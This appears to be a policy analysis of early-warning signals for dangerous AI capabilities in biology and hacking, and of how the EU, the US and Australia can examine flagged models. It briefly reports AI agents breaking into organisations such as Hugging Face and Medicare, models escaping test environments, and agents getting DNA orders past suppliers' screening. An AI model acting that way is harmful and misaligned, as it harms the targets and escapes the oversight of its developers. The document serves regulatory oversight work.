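AISI's tests had shown signs of danger for more than a year before the trial. Models passed its expert baseline in biology in early 2024, began to beat experts at troubleshooting experiments in mid-2024, and could write workable laboratory instructions by late 2024. On troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 44%, while the best models of 2025 scored a little over 80%.

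AISI also found that non-experts who used a leading model to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable version (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people who had only the internet. This figure can't be compared directly with the trial's 1.42, because it is a ratio of odds rather than of success rates. If 40% of people succeed without help, multiplying their odds by 4.7 raises this to 76%, which makes success 1.9 times as likely. The tasks also differed, since AISI's participants only had to write instructions, whereas those in the trial had to carry out the work.

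AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more did better. Hong and colleagues found no link between how much participants used a model and whether they succeeded at growing cells. AISI has published few details, and people who ask a model more questions may also be trying harder, so its result doesn't show that the model caused their success.

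Both bodies of evidence show that models had trouble with DNA assembly. AISI found that models could retrieve DNA sequences but struggled to put them together in the right order. In the trial, models often gave novices the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA.

Developers had taken precautions before the trial began. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. That August, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model would help a novice cause severe harm. Participants in the AI group could use both models, but GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks.

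The trial does not prove these precautions wrong. "We cannot rule it out" expresses uncertainty, and an interval that reaches 2.62 still leaves considerable uncertainty. But a regulator that read the labels as proof of danger would have overestimated what anyone knew.

### How high scores and a small effect can both be true

A written test measures what a model knows, while the trial measured what a beginner could do with that knowledge in eight weeks. If a beginner has a 50% chance of planning an experiment correctly and a 10% chance of then carrying it out, the chance of success is 5%. A model that made every plan perfect would raise it only to 10%. In a trial with 76 people in each group, that would mean about eight successes instead of four, a difference that chance could easily produce.

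Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because people learn manual skills better by watching someone. Novices may also have difficulty using models because they don't notice errors or don't know what to ask. AISI found that by mid-2025 models could beat experts at diagnosing problems from photographs, but 40% of the trial's AI group never uploaded an image.

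The trial could therefore understate what a more determined person could do. A co-author, writing for METR (2026), warns that participants may be slow to learn how to use AI, and that other developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. But the trial was also easier than a real attack, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into tasks, all of which an attacker would have to arrange alone.

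#### Newer evidence

The trial's models are now more than a year old, and no randomised laboratory trial with models from 2026 appears to have been published, so nobody has measured how much current models help beginners in the laboratory. Newer studies have mostly covered work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biology tasks. The same review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

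AI agents can also do some of the work themselves. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing code for laboratory robots, designing pieces of DNA, and getting DNA orders past suppliers' checks for dangerous sequences. Every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. In three laboratory tests, a robot followed scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and assembled DNA with the expected sequence.

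A new trial takes a long time to arrange. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four frontier models came out while it was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. The METR post argues that biology benchmarks could rule out danger when models scored below experts, but no longer can now that models score higher. It proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check what the benchmark scores mean. Between trials, a regulator would still have to rely on the benchmarks.

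A regulator would also need to decide what size of effect matters. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. This is only a judgement, but a regulator could compare trial results with it. A fivefold effect is well outside the interval that Hong and colleagues found for mid-2025 models.

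### Comparing the two cases

| Kind of evidence | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No public figure for Mythos Preview | Only a speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 |
| General index | Near the trend, hiding a jump in hacking | Cannot separate biology from other skills |
| Common tests | Strong evidence of a jump in April 2026 | Models ahead of experts from 2024 |
| Developers' reports | Warnings from November 2025 | Precautions from May 2025 |
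| Incidents | Attacks in 2025, break-ins during tests in 2026 | No public case of a model enabling a biological attack |
| Trials with novices | No comparable trial | Small and uncertain benefit in 2025 |

Common tests and developers' reports gave the earliest useful warnings about both hacking and biology. Compute gave no warning of either, at least to anyone outside the companies. Incidents have confirmed the danger from hacking, but none has shown a similar danger in biology. This is only weak reassurance, since few people attempt a biological attack and a failed attempt might never become public.

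The signals most likely to have overstated the danger were Anthropic's claims about finding software flaws and the written biology tests, if people took the tests as a measure of what novices could do. Nobody can yet say by how much. For biology, the only check is a trial of older models that was too small to detect a moderate effect.

Two cases are too few to establish how reliable any of these signals is. If a signal gave early warning in both, its true success rate could still be as low as 22%, because a signal with that rate has about a 5% chance of working twice in a row. The cases are also not a random sample. Researchers built tests for hacking and biology because they were already worried about them, so neither case shows whether a regulator would notice a danger that nobody expected. Both cases also concern models that turned out to be highly capable, so they provide almost no evidence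 of how often the signals would flag a harmless model.

A better reason to generalise is that the hacking tests cover more of a real attack than the biology tests do, which explains the results. A model that attacks a simulated network carries out most of the steps of a real attack on its own, so a high score is close to a demonstration of the danger. In biology, a person still has to turn the model's answers into physical work, which the tests leave out. This suggests that tests will also be a better guide to other dangers that exist entirely on computers than to those that depend on human skill. The difference could shrink as robots take over more laboratory work, because a model that can write their instructions will depend less on a novice's manual skill, and its test scores will become a better guide to what someone could do with it.

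## From a warning sign to a closer examination

When there are signs that a model is dangerous, somebody has to examine it closely enough to find out whether it is. A regulator can first screen every model it knows of, then demand deeper access to the few it flags.

### How many models to flag

The regulator has to decide how strong a warning sign must be before it flags a model for closer examination. If it sets the threshold too low, the examiners can't keep up and flagged models wait in a queue.

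Suppose a full audit takes four people three months, and the regulator has 36 examiners, the size of the EU's evaluation unit. They can complete 36 audits a year if they do nothing else. If the screen flags 60 models a year, the backlog grows by 24 a year. After two years, 48 models are waiting, and a newly flagged one will wait 16 months. By then, open-weight models would probably have the same capability, since they lag by four to seven months at hacking.

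A short check before the full audit would work better than raising the flagging point until the queue disappeared, which would make the number of dangerous models missed depend on the regulator's budget. Suppose two people spend two weeks on each flagged model, rerunning tests with better tools and asking the developer for its own results, and this clears 40 of the 60. The checks would take about 55 person-months a year and the other 20 audits would take 240, which is within the examiners' 432. A short check can clear a dangerous model by mistake, so the examiners should clear a model only if they can explain why the original sign was misleading.

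A short check makes it practical for the regulator to act on any single sign. If it waited for two signs, it would miss models that only one sign can detect. Kimi K2.5 was below the EU's compute threshold, though it scored about as high as Grok 4. Claude Mythos Preview was near the trend on a general index when its hacking results jumped. The main attacker in the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased model, so it had no public scores.

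The response can depend on how strong the warning sign is. A newspaper report might justify a letter asking the developer what happened. If the model completed an attack on a simulated network, that would justify demanding access to it.

### How the EU can respond to a warning

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even below the compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, based on criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output (such as biological sequences), benchmark results, autonomy, the tools the model can use and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could therefore use benchmark scores to designate a distilled model that compute records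 would miss. It does not appear to have announced any such designation.

A scientific panel of outside experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons, and the Commission can then decide whether to use its powers. Companies that build products on a model can also lodge complaints about its developer, as Mondaq explains.

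Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the Commission's main powers over developers of general-purpose models:

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | To check whether a developer meets its obligations |
| 92 | Test a model, or appoint experts to test it | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
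| 93 | Order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Usually after talks in which the developer can offer binding commitments |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | For breaking the rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access |

After an alert about a systemic risk, the Commission can begin an evaluation under Article 92 without first demanding information. It can ask for access to the model through the developer's online interface or other technical means, including source code. This is much more than AISI or CAISI can require.

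#### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests by then in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

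Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, but Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives more than 30 as the total for both groups, which fits Virkkunen's figures better.

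The safety questions covered how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release. The answers should help the AI Office find companies with weak procedures, but they won't necessarily reveal which models are dangerous.

The Commission asked more specific questions after the summer's break-ins. By 9 October, it had demanded information about the break-ins from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On 6 November, it asked both companies how many incidents had happened, which models had caused them and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give the Commission an overall picture, partly because companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas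 volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

The scientific panel, whose members took up their posts in June, contributed questions to these requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At that meeting, on 23 November, the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on hacking, biology and loss of control. No alert from the panel appears to have become public.

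The Commission also does not appear to have evaluated a model under Article 92. In September it was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

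The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission said it had so far sent only requests for information. Investigations opened then would come five or six months after the attack on Hugging Face. That is slow for a warning system, although the Commission has had its powers only since August.

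#### Whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing

The companies may dispute whether the Commission can act on these incidents. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act applies only to models on the market, and the models that broke out were being tested. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing, but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, this broad reading is likely to lead to legal disputes.

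If the Commission's reading holds, the Commission gains authority over an unreleased model only after the model has escaped. A developer that found a dangerous capability in the laboratory and contained the model properly could argue that the Commission had no right to examine the model yet. The EU's powers are therefore strongest for released models, about which regulators already have the most evidence.

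### The American order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a different two-stage system. National security agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Participating developers then let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

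The system covers only hacking, so a model that was unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking would not trigger it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, notes that the White House finished the framework weeks after agents broke into companies.

The White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). An official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework, and it does not appear to have done so by early December.

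Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training on the questions and attackers from learning anything from them. But regulators in other countries can't tell what a designation means, or whether a model without one passed, failed or was never tested.

#### Criticisms of the order

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It also objects that the order gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so no one can assess whether a company deserves early access.

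To fix the first problem, the federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models independently while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and work with the same agencies, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each company does. It accepts that another assessor would add time and cost but thinks both are manageable.

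An outside assessor would catch errors in how the NSA ran or interpreted its tests. But if it used the same benchmark and tools, it would probably miss the same models. The assessor would be more useful if it could write its own tasks and put extra effort into elicitation.

#### Why a government might prefer a voluntary scheme

A voluntary scheme is quick to set up. The American framework was ready two months after the president signed the order, and it needed no new law. Companies may also share more with testers who can't fine them, for the same reason that pilots report near misses to NASA. AISI's early results on Mythos Preview and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol both came from voluntary access. The order's supporters can add that light regulation lets American companies release products faster.

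In September the White House went further in this direction. Six companies signed an accord promising internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a review by the board. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with the June order, which at least has the government examine models. Under the accord, the companies hire the auditors themselves. They agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The public can check whether the companies meet these dates, but the accord provides no penalty for missing them.

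US agencies also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, including notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The state laws mostly require reports only after harm, so a company that followed these practices would report some incidents that the laws don't cover.

### What happens when a company says no

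Voluntary access lasts only as long as the company agrees to it. Anthropic gave AISI early access to Mythos Preview but reportedly decided later in 2026 not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI could not require access, even though it had already built the tests and had results from an earlier model for comparison.

The decision may not have been entirely Anthropic's, because the White House reportedly asked for new models to be withheld from AISI. A company that is willing to cooperate with a foreign tester can therefore be unable to do so, and one government's voluntary scheme can interfere with another's.

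A regulator could treat a company's refusal to allow outside testing as a warning sign. Suppose, as an invented example, that companies refuse testing for 10% of harmless models and 30% of dangerous ones. A refusal then triples the odds that a model is dangerous, so a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous now has a 25% chance. A refusal is much weaker evidence if a government asked the company to refuse, but it would still be a mistake to treat an untested model as if it had passed.

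### Open-weight models can't refuse

Governments can fully test an open-weight model without asking the developer, which regulators can almost never do with a closed model. But they can do so only after release, when it is too late to stop the model from spreading. Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but this won't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Regulators have less access to a closed model but more control over it, because the developer can switch it off or add a filter for every user at once.

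| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Can a government test it before release? | If the developer agrees or the law requires it | If the developer agrees or the law requires it |
| Can a government test it fully after release? | Only with the developer's help | Yes |
| Can the developer withdraw it after release? | Yes | No, copies remain in use |

For open-weight models, the second stage therefore mostly helps defenders. If examiners find within a few days that a new model can exploit a certain kind of flaw, companies can look for it in their own systems before attackers have built tools around the model. An examination that takes three months would give them much less time.

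A government could keep tests, computing power and staff ready for foreign releases. AISI and CAISI's preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 in July, which used only two hacking tests, is one example. It shows that an early test may have to be narrow while the developer still hosts the model. A regulator could publish a first result like this, then repeat the assessment once it had the model on its own servers.

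Some developers might allow more time for a closer examination. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks, which would have been long enough for a foreign institute to run a short check if the company had allowed one.

### Who should carry out the examination

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of this work, so that governments don't have to hire all the experts themselves. They recommend the lowest of their four levels of audit, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second level for the companies closest to the state of the art. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole.

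Events such as a new release or a serious incident would trigger a further review, and software would continuously monitor for smaller changes. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer held. A warning from a regulator's screen could also trigger a review, and the regulator could ask for a higher level of audit if the warning was strong.

The obvious weakness of audits is that companies usually pay for their own. Brundage and colleagues propose rules to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a separate body to supervise the auditors. They also call for research into other ways to pay for audits. Until these safeguards exist, a regulator should give a clean audit less weight if the company chose and paid the auditor.

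The EU's AI Office is working on standards for outside evaluators. It has proposed scoring them on their qualifications and their independence from the developer, and it discussed the proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The European Commission is also considering embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. Its *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on this in January 2027. Questions for the workshop include whether evaluators should see internal-only models and incident records, and on what grounds a company could delay publication. Embedded evaluators could notice a dangerous model before its release, while no outside signal reliably reveals one that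 early. Placing them in every company would be too expensive, but the EU counts only about 10 companies with the most advanced models.

#### Australia's planned regulator

Australia plans to make independent evaluation a legal requirement instead of relying on companies' consent. On 10 November 2026, its government announced a law that would require frontier AI companies operating in the country to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute.

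On the same day, the government published the 18 recommendations from its review of the OpenAI agent's Medicare break-in and accepted all of them. One was to consider requiring reports, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. These reports would cover events such as the Medicare breach, which ordinary data-breach laws might miss.

Piper Alderman points out that the government has not yet said which companies the law will cover, what an independent evaluation will involve or how large the penalties will be. Australia also has less leverage than the EU because its market is smaller, so a company that objected to giving access might not offer its model there. The duty to report could still help other countries if Australia shared what it learned.

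### What happens after a false alarm

Any system that acts on a single warning sign will examine many harmless models, so it matters how easily a developer can show that its model isn't dangerous. The schemes differ widely on this.

| Scheme | What can start an examination | What happens if the model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute, designation, an alert, a complaint or an incident | The developer can contest the presumption based on compute, or ask for a reassessment six months after a designation |
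| US order | A result above a classified threshold | Government access ends after 30 days at most, with no public way to challenge a designation |
| Graded audits | A new release, a serious incident or another major change | The company can correct factual errors, and the auditor reports what it found |
| Australia's plan | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |
| Rapid assessment of foreign releases | The release itself | Testers publish a low result, and the model stays available throughout |

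A developer whose model is mistakenly designated in the EU would have to meet the obligations for systemic-risk models for at least six months and would need new reasons to get them lifted, which could be expensive. A mistake under the American order causes a delay of at most 30 days, but the developer may never learn why the NSA flagged its model. Brundage and colleagues would let a company dispute an auditor's facts but not influence the conclusions, which seems a sensible rule for regulators too.

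A rapid assessment imposes no duties on the developer, but it can still harm the developer if a first result exaggerates the danger and customers leave before the testers publish a correction. The testers can reduce this risk by stating which tests they ran and when they expect to finish the rest.

The regulator should also record its false alarms, which can help it choose a better threshold for flagging models. Suppose it audits 20 models that it flagged only because of their training compute, and none has a dangerous capability. If the audits are reliable and the models are typical, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of such models have one. It could then give the next model flagged only for its compute a short check instead of a full audit, and spend the time saved on models flagged for other reasons.
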